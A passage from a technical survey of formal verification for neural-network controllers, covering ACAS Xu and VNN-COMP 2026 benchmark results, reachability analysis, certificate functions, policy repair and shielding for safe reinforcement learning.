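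In mixed-integer programming, the variable d also splits a ReLU into its two cases. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions above describe the region between the ReLU and the line (x + 1)/2. Exact search and bound computation can therefore be combined, and the best tools do so. For ReLU networks, branch and bound is both sound and complete.

The tools differ a great deal in what they split. Everett describes a method for finding a network's output range that first runs the network on random inputs, which gives a range of outputs that certainly occur. If the output bounds for some piece of the input box fall inside this range, the method stops splitting that piece, because splitting it further can't change the answer.

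If an agent chooses the action with the highest score, proving which action it picks requires one bound for each rival action. To prove that it always picks "left" in some box of inputs, the verifier shows that the score for left minus the score for forward stays above zero, and that the score for left minus the score for right does too. Bounding these differences directly works better than bounding each score separately, because separate bounds ignore how the scores vary together, as with h₁ − h₂ above.

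### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that gives aircraft turning advice. Its networks are the oldest benchmark in the field, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs describe the distance between the aircraft and an intruder, their angles and their speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score.

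Engineers first computed a large table of scores for the possible situations and then trained these networks to imitate it, rather than having them learn by trial and error. The networks take far less memory than the table. Julian, Lopez and colleagues describe the idea in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). A verifier uses only the weights, so a proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained. But engineers can compare an ACAS Xu network with its table, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference, so they have to judge its behaviour against whatever properties somebody thought to write down.

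The benchmark has ten such properties. Property 3, for example, is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The verifier gets a range for each input and looks for a point in those ranges where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. A proof shows that the network advises a turn in all these situations, but not that the turn is in the right direction or that the two aircraft miss each other.

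Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The first attempts at these proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per query, and three tools decided all 186. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. PyRAT, one of the three tools, took one to three seconds for each of the first 45 queries.

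The 47 failures are perhaps the more instructive result. Although these networks imitate a carefully computed table, for a quarter of the queries there is a specific situation in which the network breaks the stated rule. Random tests could easily miss some of these situations.

The result of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, and it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

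### What the 2026 competition measured

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool on rented computers of equal cost and use standard file formats for networks and properties. Each query has a time limit, and a benchmark's limits may add up to about six hours. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which keeps benchmarks with a thousand queries from dominating the total.

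The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had eleven teams, 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years.

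The table below compares some of the 2026 benchmarks. "Varying inputs" is the number of inputs that can change within a query, and the last column gives the share of queries that the most successful tool decided.

| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Varying inputs | Queries | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
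| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | up to 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Control networks are much smaller than image networks, but the difficulty of a query also depends on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the input box. A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the box needs no splitting. The VGGNet16 network is about ten thousand times as large as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel vary. The Relusplitter benchmark uses a program that rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more ReLUs that can switch, which makes the properties harder to prove. Even a small control network can therefore be slow to verify when the query covers a wide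 range of speeds and distances.

In the taxiing benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft using camera images. The controller is attached to a second network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools decided all 60 queries. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a wet runway if the generator never produces one.

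An engineer with a new network may get worse results than these. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it, and ACAS Xu has been public for years, so developers can tune their tools to it. NeuralSAT's developers report that they don't tune their tool, and it still decided 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, so tuning probably explains little of that result, though it may matter more on unfamiliar networks.

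### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on policies that learned by trial and error. The verifiers check whether sensor noise can change the agent's chosen action. The tasks include the cart-pole; LunarLander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft; and Dubins rejoin, in which a simulated aircraft takes up position beside a leader. All the policies are ordinary layered ReLU networks.

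Most tools performed about equally well on ACAS Xu, but their performance differed more on these tasks. As the number of queries grew, tools based on bounds began to outperform exact solvers. So success on ACAS Xu doesn't guarantee that a tool will be fast on policies from reinforcement learning, even when the networks are similar in size.

A counterexample shows that a policy fails somewhere, but to repair the policy, an engineer needs to know where else it fails. Some methods therefore map the failing region by splitting the input box, as in branch and bound. They add a piece to the map if the bounds show that every input in it leads to a forbidden output, discard it if the bounds show that none does, and split the remaining pieces again.

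Splitting the pieces along the edge of the failing region can take a very long time. On a collision-avoidance network called VCAS, mapping the region exactly took 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP, which stops earlier, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds. Two other methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, covered about as much in less than a second. They also use random samples. If 1,000 random points in a piece all break the property, then with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of that piece does.

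For each of the three reinforcement-learning tasks, the results below give the share of the failing region that the method mapped, its error (roughly, the share of the map outside that region) and the time it took.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 75.5%, 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
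| Dubins rejoin | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

Marzari helped develop both sampling methods, and the figures come from his earlier comparison, so an independent test would be welcome. The figures still look useful for debugging, because an engineer could use a map that covers three quarters of the failures to decide where to collect more training data or where a shield should intervene.

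A quarter of the failing inputs lie outside the map, so it does not guarantee that the policy satisfies the property everywhere outside it. That guarantee requires an over-approximation of the failing region, which contains every failing input. Methods for computing one exist, but Marzari and colleagues report that they still scale poorly to large policies.

### Rounding errors

A verifier's proof usually assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the computer that runs the policy rounds every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000. A node that adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 therefore outputs 0, although the true sum is 1. A verifier that ignores rounding could prove that this node's output is always above 0.5, even though the program outputs 0.

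Few trained networks have weights like that, and ordinary rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when an output is very close to the limit. The engineer can allow for them by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that the safe action's score is at least 0.001 higher than any other, and checking that rounding can't change the scores enough to close that gap.

The verifier also rounds its own calculations, so its bounds may be slightly wrong. A tool can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers state that its results remain valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors.

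Rounding also makes it hard to judge a verifier's answers. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Loosening the conditions changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" that broke it only within the tolerance.

In 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated set. They then ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output was forbidden without any tolerance, the counterexample counted as correct and could show that a rival tool's proof was wrong. If the output was forbidden only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample got its points, but the result couldn't count against other tools. This makes the verdict repeatable, but Ladner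 and colleagues admit that it doesn't settle the borderline cases, because the reference program also rounds.

### Mistakes in the verifier and in the question

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, the winner. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean many false proofs.

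False proofs are more dangerous and harder to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple way to check that none exists. If every tool misses a counterexample, nobody notices, so the competition includes some queries with known answers. One set encodes 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT puzzles as networks. Another contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them.

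On some benchmarks, a tool can score well without proving anything. SobolBox tests a network at many points, looks for the extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if they are all acceptable. Its developer says this method is not sound, but on ACAS Xu it gave 157 correct answers and no wrong ones. On a benchmark of image-recognition transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's creators had already removed most of the queries for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that called every property true would also have scored well.

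Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It had no incorrect results in the main track, while most of the hand-written tools had at least one. That is good evidence that Vibecheck can be trusted, but it comes from testing, which verification is meant to improve on. It would be better for a verifier to write out its proof in enough detail for a small, separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

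The query itself can also be wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users of the standard property language have to negate the property they want by hand, because the tool searches for a violation. Tools read a copy of the network translated into the ONNX format, whose documentation defines some operations only loosely. Until 2026 the property language also lacked a precise grammar, so different tools could interpret the same file differently. A new version fixes this, but it doesn't prevent mistakes such as writing a property in degrees when the network takes radians.

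### What carries over to NEAT networks

None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe came from neuroevolution, and Marzari and colleagues don't mention evolved wiring among the network types their survey covers. Networks trained with evolution strategies raise no new problem, because they normally have the same layers as other networks and differ only in how their weights were found. Whether the proof methods apply to NEAT networks has to be judged from how the methods work.

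NEAT's small networks are much easier to verify. Suppose an evolved cart-pole controller has four inputs and ten hidden nodes. Dividing each input range into 20 parts gives 160,000 boxes, and computing interval bounds for one box takes perhaps fifty multiplications, so a laptop can check them all in under a second. Even this crudest of methods could therefore prove many properties of such a controller, provided that its outputs don't come too close to the limit the property sets.

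The irregular wiring is mostly an inconvenience. NEAT can connect an input directly to a node deep in the network, but many verification tools accept only full layers. Networks in one competition benchmark had a similar problem and were rewritten as layered networks in which many weights are zero. The same method works for NEAT networks without loops, though it requires extra nodes that just pass values along. More flexible tools, including α,β-CROWN, can handle general wiring directly.

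The sigmoids are a more serious obstacle. Stanley and Miikkulainen used a steep version, 1/(1 + e^(−4.9x)), in their NEAT experiments. As x goes from −1 to 1, the standard sigmoid rises from 0.27 to 0.73, but the steep one rises from 0.007 to 0.993, nearly its entire range. Near zero, the standard sigmoid shrinks an interval to about a quarter of its width, while the steep one stretches it by about a fifth. Bounds therefore loosen faster as they pass through the network, and straight lines fit the curve less well. The verifier has to split the problem into more cases, and it can't finish a case by fixing a node as on or off.

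The competition has one loosely related benchmark, a set of traffic-sign networks whose nodes output only +1 or −1. A sigmoid becomes this kind of step when it is infinitely steep. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 properties, but this is weak evidence. 36 of the properties were false, which left at most nine to prove, and the networks are much larger than those NEAT typically produces.

Loops in the network cause a different problem, because the output then also depends on the network's memory. For NEAT's two-pole controller with a single self-connected node, the memory is one number between 0 and 1. A verifier can treat this number as an additional input and try to prove the property for every value it could have. A proof then holds whatever the agent has seen before, but a counterexample may use a memory value that never occurs together with that observation. With dozens of memory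 nodes, most of the combinations the verifier considers may never occur, and Marzari and colleagues list describing the ones that do as an open problem.

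## Proofs about behaviour over time

Kresse and colleagues test their controllers on a simulated car that follows another car. In the simulation, full braking reduces the closing speed by 100 metres a second every second. Suppose the car is 2.5 metres behind and closing at 20 metres a second. If it brakes fully now, it closes only 2 metres of the gap and avoids a collision. If the controller does nothing for one step of 0.1 seconds, the cars are still half a metre apart, but no action can then prevent a collision.

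A single-decision check with the rule "no collision during the next step" would accept the decision to do nothing. An engineer can fix the rule by replacing the collision states with the losing set, which contains every state from which a collision is unavoidable. For this car, at closing speed v, the losing set contains the states where the distance is v²/200 or less, so a verifier can check one decision at a time that the car never enters it. For most systems nobody has a formula for the losing set, and the verifier has to analyse whole runs.

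### The ACAS Xu networks in flight

Verifiers can settle all 186 single-decision queries about the ACAS Xu networks, but none of these queries covers whether the system keeps aircraft apart, which is its purpose. Bak and Tran (2022) checked this directly in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

The assumptions make the task easy for the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice instantly and exactly, turning at 1.5° a second for a weak turn and 3° a second for a strong one. The two aircraft count as colliding if they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they are at the same altitude. A real system would also have to cope with sensor noise, slow pilots and intruders that turn, so it should at least be safe under these easier conditions.

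The search starts from the collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran first put a rounding step in front of the networks, so that positions, speeds and headings take a limited number of values. They divide the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, the program computes exactly which states one second earlier would lead into it under a given turn. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps the ones for which the networks advise that turn. Then it repeats the step from the states it kept. If no states remain, no flight of the rounded system can end in that piece. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

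It usually found one in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one of them, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder comes up from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system advises a turn back into it. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran think this jump is probably the cause.

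Random simulation finds some of these failures. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about 7 per 150 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged. The fastest aircraft in the converging collisions was flying at 343 feet a second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964. Simulation studies also tend to compare the number of collisions with and without the system. The system can do well on that comparison and still cause collisions that would not have happened otherwise, as in the encounter with the intruder from behind.

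Bak and Tran did get a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only to the system with the rounding step, so relying on it would mean installing the rounded version, which usually performs slightly worse. It also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 1,200 feet a second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, which is enough to pass through a danger zone 1,000 feet across. Enlarging the sets of states would cover the time between checks, but Bak and Tran leave this out for simplicity.

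### Following a set of states forward

Bak and Tran could compute each backward step exactly because an aircraft that turns at a constant rate obeys linear equations. Most systems don't allow exact computation, and most tools work forward with over-approximations, a method called reachability analysis.

The verifier starts with a box of starting states. It bounds the network's outputs over the box, as it would for a single decision. It then applies the equations of motion to the box and the range of actions to get a new box that contains every possible next state. A more thorough tool also bounds the states between steps. If the new box contains no unsafe states, the verifier repeats the procedure from that box. For the cart-pole, 500 successive boxes within the limits prove that the pole stays up for 500 steps. If a new box lies inside an earlier one, the proof covers unlimited time, because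 all later states must fall within boxes already checked.

The main weakness of this method is that its errors compound. Suppose a system's state is one number x, each step adds an action u to x, and the policy is u = −0.5x. The next state is x + u = 0.5x, so each step halves the interval of possible states. If x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that treats x and u as independent has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although this never happens, so its next interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5. Its interval keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 at each step instead of halving. After ten steps it is about 58 times as wide as the starting interval, so the verifier can't prove that x stays below 50, although the policy is stable and the true interval has shrunk to about a thousandth of its starting width.

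*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) calls this the dependency problem. It also describes the wrapping effect, which comes from the shape of the box. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and each step rotates it by 45°. A square of states rotates into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the verifier's box is 16 times as wide as the original.

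Splitting reduces both errors. In the one-number example, the verifier can cut the interval from −1 to 1 into 20 pieces. For the piece from 0.9 to 1, the action lies between −0.5 and −0.45, so the next state lies between 0.4 and 0.55. The upper limit over all pieces is then 0.55 instead of 1.5. If the verifier merges the pieces after each step and cuts the result into 20 again, the interval shrinks to about 1/400 of its original width in ten steps. But the number of boxes at every step grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

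Zonotopes avoid the problem by recording where the uncertainty comes from. The verifier writes x = e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then u = −0.5e, and x + u = 0.5e, which is exact. With several state variables, each one is a constant plus a weighted sum of the same unknown numbers, and the set of all possible states is a zonotope. A rotated square is also a zonotope, so rotation causes no error. A ReLU that may be on or off isn't linear, so the verifier approximates it with a linear function and adds a new unknown number to cover the error. These unknowns accumulate over many steps, and the verifier has to merge some of them, which loosens the bounds again.

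Taylor models do something similar with curves. They approximate a function by a polynomial plus a small interval that contains the error. Suppose the policy is u = −sin x, the next state is x + u, and x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Then u equals −x + x³/6 to within 0.0003. The x terms cancel in the sum, so the next state is x³/6 to within 0.0003, which is within 0.022 of zero. A verifier that treated x and u as independent would have to allow for next states up to 0.98 from zero.

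Evans and Armellin apply Taylor polynomials to two neural networks that control spacecraft. The networks learned to imitate optimal flights and use sine as their activation function. Evans and Armellin insert each network into the equations of motion and express the outcome of the whole flight as a fourth-order polynomial in the starting position. If the estimated error is too large, the program halves the region of starting positions, which reduces the bound on the error by a factor of 32.

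The first controller steers a spacecraft to a target in orbit. The program split the starting region into 35 pieces and classed 30 of them, or 92.2% of the region, as safe. From these pieces, the spacecraft gets within roughly 5 metres of the target at a relative speed of about a centimetre a second. The second controller steers a spacecraft from Earth to Mars, and the program split its starting region into 478 pieces. In some directions, a tiny displacement from the planned start puts the spacecraft in a piece from which it may arrive too fast. Evans and Armellin suggest that this controller might need retraining.

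These results are slightly weaker than proofs, because the program only estimates the error of its polynomials. It fits an exponential curve to the sizes of the terms it has computed and extrapolates to the next one. This is reasonable for smooth functions on small regions, but a strict proof needs a limit that the error can't exceed. A piece classed as unsafe may also be safe, because its bounds may be too loose.

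### Certificate functions

With a certificate function, a verifier can prove something about a whole run by checking a single step. Write x′ = f(x, π(x)) for the state that follows x when the policy is π. A barrier function B is a function of the state with three properties:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x

B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

Every run starts where B is at most zero. The third condition keeps it there, and the second ensures that this region contains no unsafe states. For the halving system with starting states between −1 and 1 and unsafe states beyond 2 in either direction, B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies all three conditions. This proves that the system is safe forever, without computing any boxes. The set where B ≤ 0 is much like the shield's set K, except that the policy's own action must keep the system inside, whereas K only requires that some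 action does. People also use barrier functions as filters that correct a policy's actions at run time.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state x\*. It satisfies

V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(x′) < V(x) for every x other than x\* with V(x) ≤ c

V is like an energy that falls at every step. If the policy, the physics and V are continuous and the region where V ≤ c is bounded, every run that starts in the region stays there and converges to x\*. For the halving system, V(x) = x² works because V(x′) is a quarter of V(x).

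When the environment is random, V may sometimes rise by bad luck, so the condition applies to its average. The function V must then be a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is never higher than its current value. To bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, it has to satisfy

V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x

V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x

E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) for every state x that is not unsafe

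V(x) ≤ p for every starting state x

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most p, because the average value of V can't rise above p and each run that reaches an unsafe state contributes at least 1 to the average.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a walkway that ends in a drop. At each step it moves one metre away from the drop with probability ¾ and one metre towards it with probability ¼. Let d be its distance from the drop in metres, and let V = (1/3)ᵈ. The expected value of V after the next step is ¾ · (1/3)ᵈ⁺¹ + ¼ · (1/3)ᵈ⁻¹, which equals (1/3)ᵈ, so the condition holds. If the robot starts five metres away, the probability that it ever falls is at most (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%.

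The hard part is finding the function. A common approach is to make V or B a neural network too and train it with the policy. A verifier then searches for states that break the conditions, and the training program adds these states to its data and trains again. The loop may never end, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind, LSNC-ReLU, in the 2026 verification competition. It has a neural-network controller for a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that moves in two dimensions, and a Lyapunov function V trained along with the controller. Each query covers the ring of states where V lies between two randomly chosen numbers, c₁ and c₂. The physics of a quadrotor involves sines and cosines, which many tools can't handle, so the benchmark uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate the physics.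 The verifier can then treat the controller, the physics and V as one large ReLU network, which turns a question about stability over unlimited time into an ordinary single-decision query.

This is convenient, but the proof then applies only to a drone that moves as the small network predicts. To extend it to the real equations, one would have to bound the network's error and show that V still falls at every step when the next state is off by any amount within that bound.

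### Bounding the probability of a collision

Plain reachability analysis is poorly suited to random environments because it treats a one-in-a-billion outcome the same as a likely one. If an intruding aircraft may accelerate in any direction, some sequence of accelerations usually leads to a collision, so the system counts as unsafe. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead compute an upper limit on the probability of a collision in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*.

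They study VerticalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Like the ACAS Xu networks, its networks imitate a large table. Each has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues divide the inputs into cells and use a verifier to find which advice the network could give somewhere in each cell. This gives an abstracted policy, which maps each cell to a set of possible actions. They then apply model checking, which computes the probability of an event in a system with finitely many states. The limit P(c) on the probability of a collision from cell c is

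P(c) = max over a of Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′)

The first maximum is over the actions the network might take in the cell. The sum is over the possible random outcomes i of action a, each with probability pᵢ, and the second maximum is over the cells c′ outcome i could lead to. The program sets P to 1 for collision cells and 0 for the others, then applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

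Suppose an action has a 70% chance of an outcome that could lead to either of two cells, with limits 0.03 and 0.13, and a 30% chance of leading to a cell with limit 0.02. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.097. If every state led to the cell with limit 0.03, the correct limit would be 0.027. Such errors build up from cell to cell, and in the first tests, which fixed the intruder's vertical speed, the limit came out as 1, which guarantees nothing. Katz and colleagues then split a cell whenever the cells it could lead to had very different limits, which lowered the limit to 0.0305. When they also split cells in which different actions carried very different risks, it fell to 0.0268.

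For the full system, the probability of a near collision is guaranteed to be less than 6.05% from any starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft pass each other. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and a longer one could probably lower this limit.

A 6% chance of a near collision is high, but it applies to the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. The pilots are also modelled pessimistically, as responding a second late and accelerating in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The risk in simulations was somewhat lower but followed the same pattern. Early on, the analysis also exposed a mistake in how the networks had been generated.

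### Policies that are easier to check

An engineer can also choose a policy that makes the proof easy. A decision tree, for example, picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the pole leaning right by more than 2°?". Each path through the tree assigns a single action to a box of states, so the proof doesn't have to bound the output of a neural network.

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, so VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a neural network first and then trains a tree to imitate it. VIPER runs the current tree on the task, records the states it visits, and looks up what the network would do in each of them. It then fits a new tree to all the data so far and repeats. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward, so that the tree's limited number of splits are used where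 mistakes matter. The three researchers used VIPER to produce a cart-pole tree that they could prove stable and a tree for a simplified game of Pong that provably never loses. Both trees scored as well as the original networks.

A proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network, so the tree has to be the policy that people use. This may be a disadvantage on harder tasks. Katz and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that neural networks did better than decision trees at aircraft collision avoidance and needed much less storage.

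Other methods keep the network but round its inputs, as Bak and Tran do, and use the verifier during training. Kresse and colleagues describe Trainify, which divides the state space into cells and trains a network that chooses the same action throughout each cell. A model checker then checks whether the trained system satisfies the property. If it doesn't, Trainify divides the cells more finely and trains again. The checker never has to bound the network's outputs because each cell has only one action.

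Another approach includes the verifier's bounds in the training score. A policy then loses points if its bounds come close to the unsafe states, even if its actual runs don't. This favours policies that are both safe and easy to bound, which helps because two policies that drive equally well can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The final policy still needs a separate proof, since a better training score doesn't establish that the bounds stay clear of the unsafe states everywhere.

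### Repair after a failed proof

When a proof fails, training the policy further on the failures may fix them, but it can also change the policy elsewhere and create new failures. Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, which changes only the actions that prevent a proof.

ReachECO works on policies that take one action in each cell of the state space. The experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which consist of small lookup tables but are trained with gradients like an ordinary network. The program runs a forward reachability analysis until some box of states leads to an unsafe state. It then looks for another action that is safe from that box. If there is none, as with the car that did nothing for too long, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for two steps. It keeps going back until it finds an action early enough to help. Boxes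 from which no action helps go into a losing set, so the program doesn't have to examine them again.

Each repair limits which actions are acceptable in certain cells, and two repairs may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for a single choice of actions that satisfies every repair and stays close to the original policy. The program then repeats the reachability analysis, because a changed action may lead to states it hasn't examined.

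Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any policy it returns as repaired is safe, given the model. If the procedure also tries every possible action, it finds a repair whenever the reachability analysis could confirm one. It can still miss a repair that works if the over-approximation is too loose to prove the repair safe.

In the first of the three tasks, car following, five trained controllers collided in 12% to 33% of test runs. After the repair, all five had a proof of safety over unlimited time, starting from about 96% of the states in which the car is closing in and can still avoid a collision. The repair also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Given the formula for the losing set, ReachECO changed the action in about 8% of states. A rival method that retrained the controllers on their failures also led to a proof, but it changed the action in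 97% of states. When neither method had the formula, ReachECO still succeeded in about 19 seconds, while further training with a safety reward produced no controller that passed all its test runs.

In the second task, a spacecraft must dock with another without going too fast. More than 850 steps pass before all the possible states have reached the dock. One controller needed no changes. A second had passed all 1,000 of its test runs, but the program had to change five cells before it could prove the controller safe. The third had failed in about 24% of runs from the region that the proof had to cover, and it needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The program took between 15 minutes and a little over an hour on each controller. The result is impressive because no tool in a 2025 competition had verified the standard network for this task over its full starting region.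 The type of controller probably explains much of the success, though, since there was no ordinary network to bound.

The third task is a car that drives around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 test runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed the analysis. The test runs almost never entered some of the changed cells, and Kresse and colleagues say they can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the bounds were too loose. The difference doesn't matter much to somebody who needs a guarantee, because the repair is quick and the new controller has a proof.

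ReachECO slows down when it has to go back many steps. On a smaller version of the first task, it took 163 seconds on average without a losing set and 3 seconds with the exact losing set. All three tasks also have only a few state variables.

### The model of the environment

All of these proofs apply to a real system only if the equations describe it accurately. In the car-following task, the cars can brake at 100 metres per second squared, while an ordinary car on a dry road can manage perhaps 8. To lose a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the simulated car needs 2 metres and the ordinary car needs 25. The proof is correct for the simulated car, but the repaired controller would soon cause a collision in an ordinary one.

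Engineers usually deal with smaller errors by adding an unknown disturbance to the model. Suppose each step of the halving system also adds some number between −0.1 and 0.1, so the next state is 0.5x plus the disturbance. If x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, it stays there forever, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. This guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances within that limit. If the real disturbance can reach 0.3, however, x can get close to 0.6. No calculation within the model can establish that 0.1 is the right limit, so somebody has to measure the real system, and measurements leave uncertainty about cases that nobody has observed.

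Cameras make the modelling problem much harder. A proof about a whole run requires knowing which image the camera produces in each state, and no equation gives that for a real street. An image generator like the one in the taxiing benchmark can supply these images, but it then becomes part of the model. Without a generator, there are also far too many inputs to divide into cells, and Katz and colleagues say that their method won't scale to images.

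A recurrent network's memory causes similar growth, because its values become part of the state. Dividing each of the cart-pole's four state variables into 20 pieces makes 160,000 boxes. Adding ten memory nodes, each divided the same way, raises the number to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Zonotopes and Taylor models grow more slowly, but they lose accuracy as the number of steps increases.

When there are several agents, each is part of the others' environment. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a faster intruder that is trying to collide can always do so. But if both aircraft use the same system, neither flies straight, and a proof that assumes straight flight doesn't apply. A verifier can instead analyse all the aircraft together, with one copy of the policy for each, but every additional aircraft adds its own position, speed and heading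 to the state. Proofs about pairs of aircraft aren't enough, because a turn that takes an aircraft away from one neighbour may take it towards another.

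## Guarantees enforced while the agent runs

A shield like the one for the cart-pole guarantees a property without any analysis of the network, so the network can be trained by evolution or gradient descent and can keep learning. The hard part is computing the set K of states from which a safe action always exists.

### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to construct shields automatically from a written property. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

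The first step is to write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. With G for "always" and X for "one step later", the rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. Software translates a formula for this property into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when they break the property.

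The second step is to build an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that must allow everything the real environment might do. For the tank, it covers the water level and the limits on the flow. It leaves out how the heating cost depends on the level, which the agent has to learn.

The third step combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment, in which the environment may do anything the abstraction allows. A program finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid an error forever. It first removes the error states, then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

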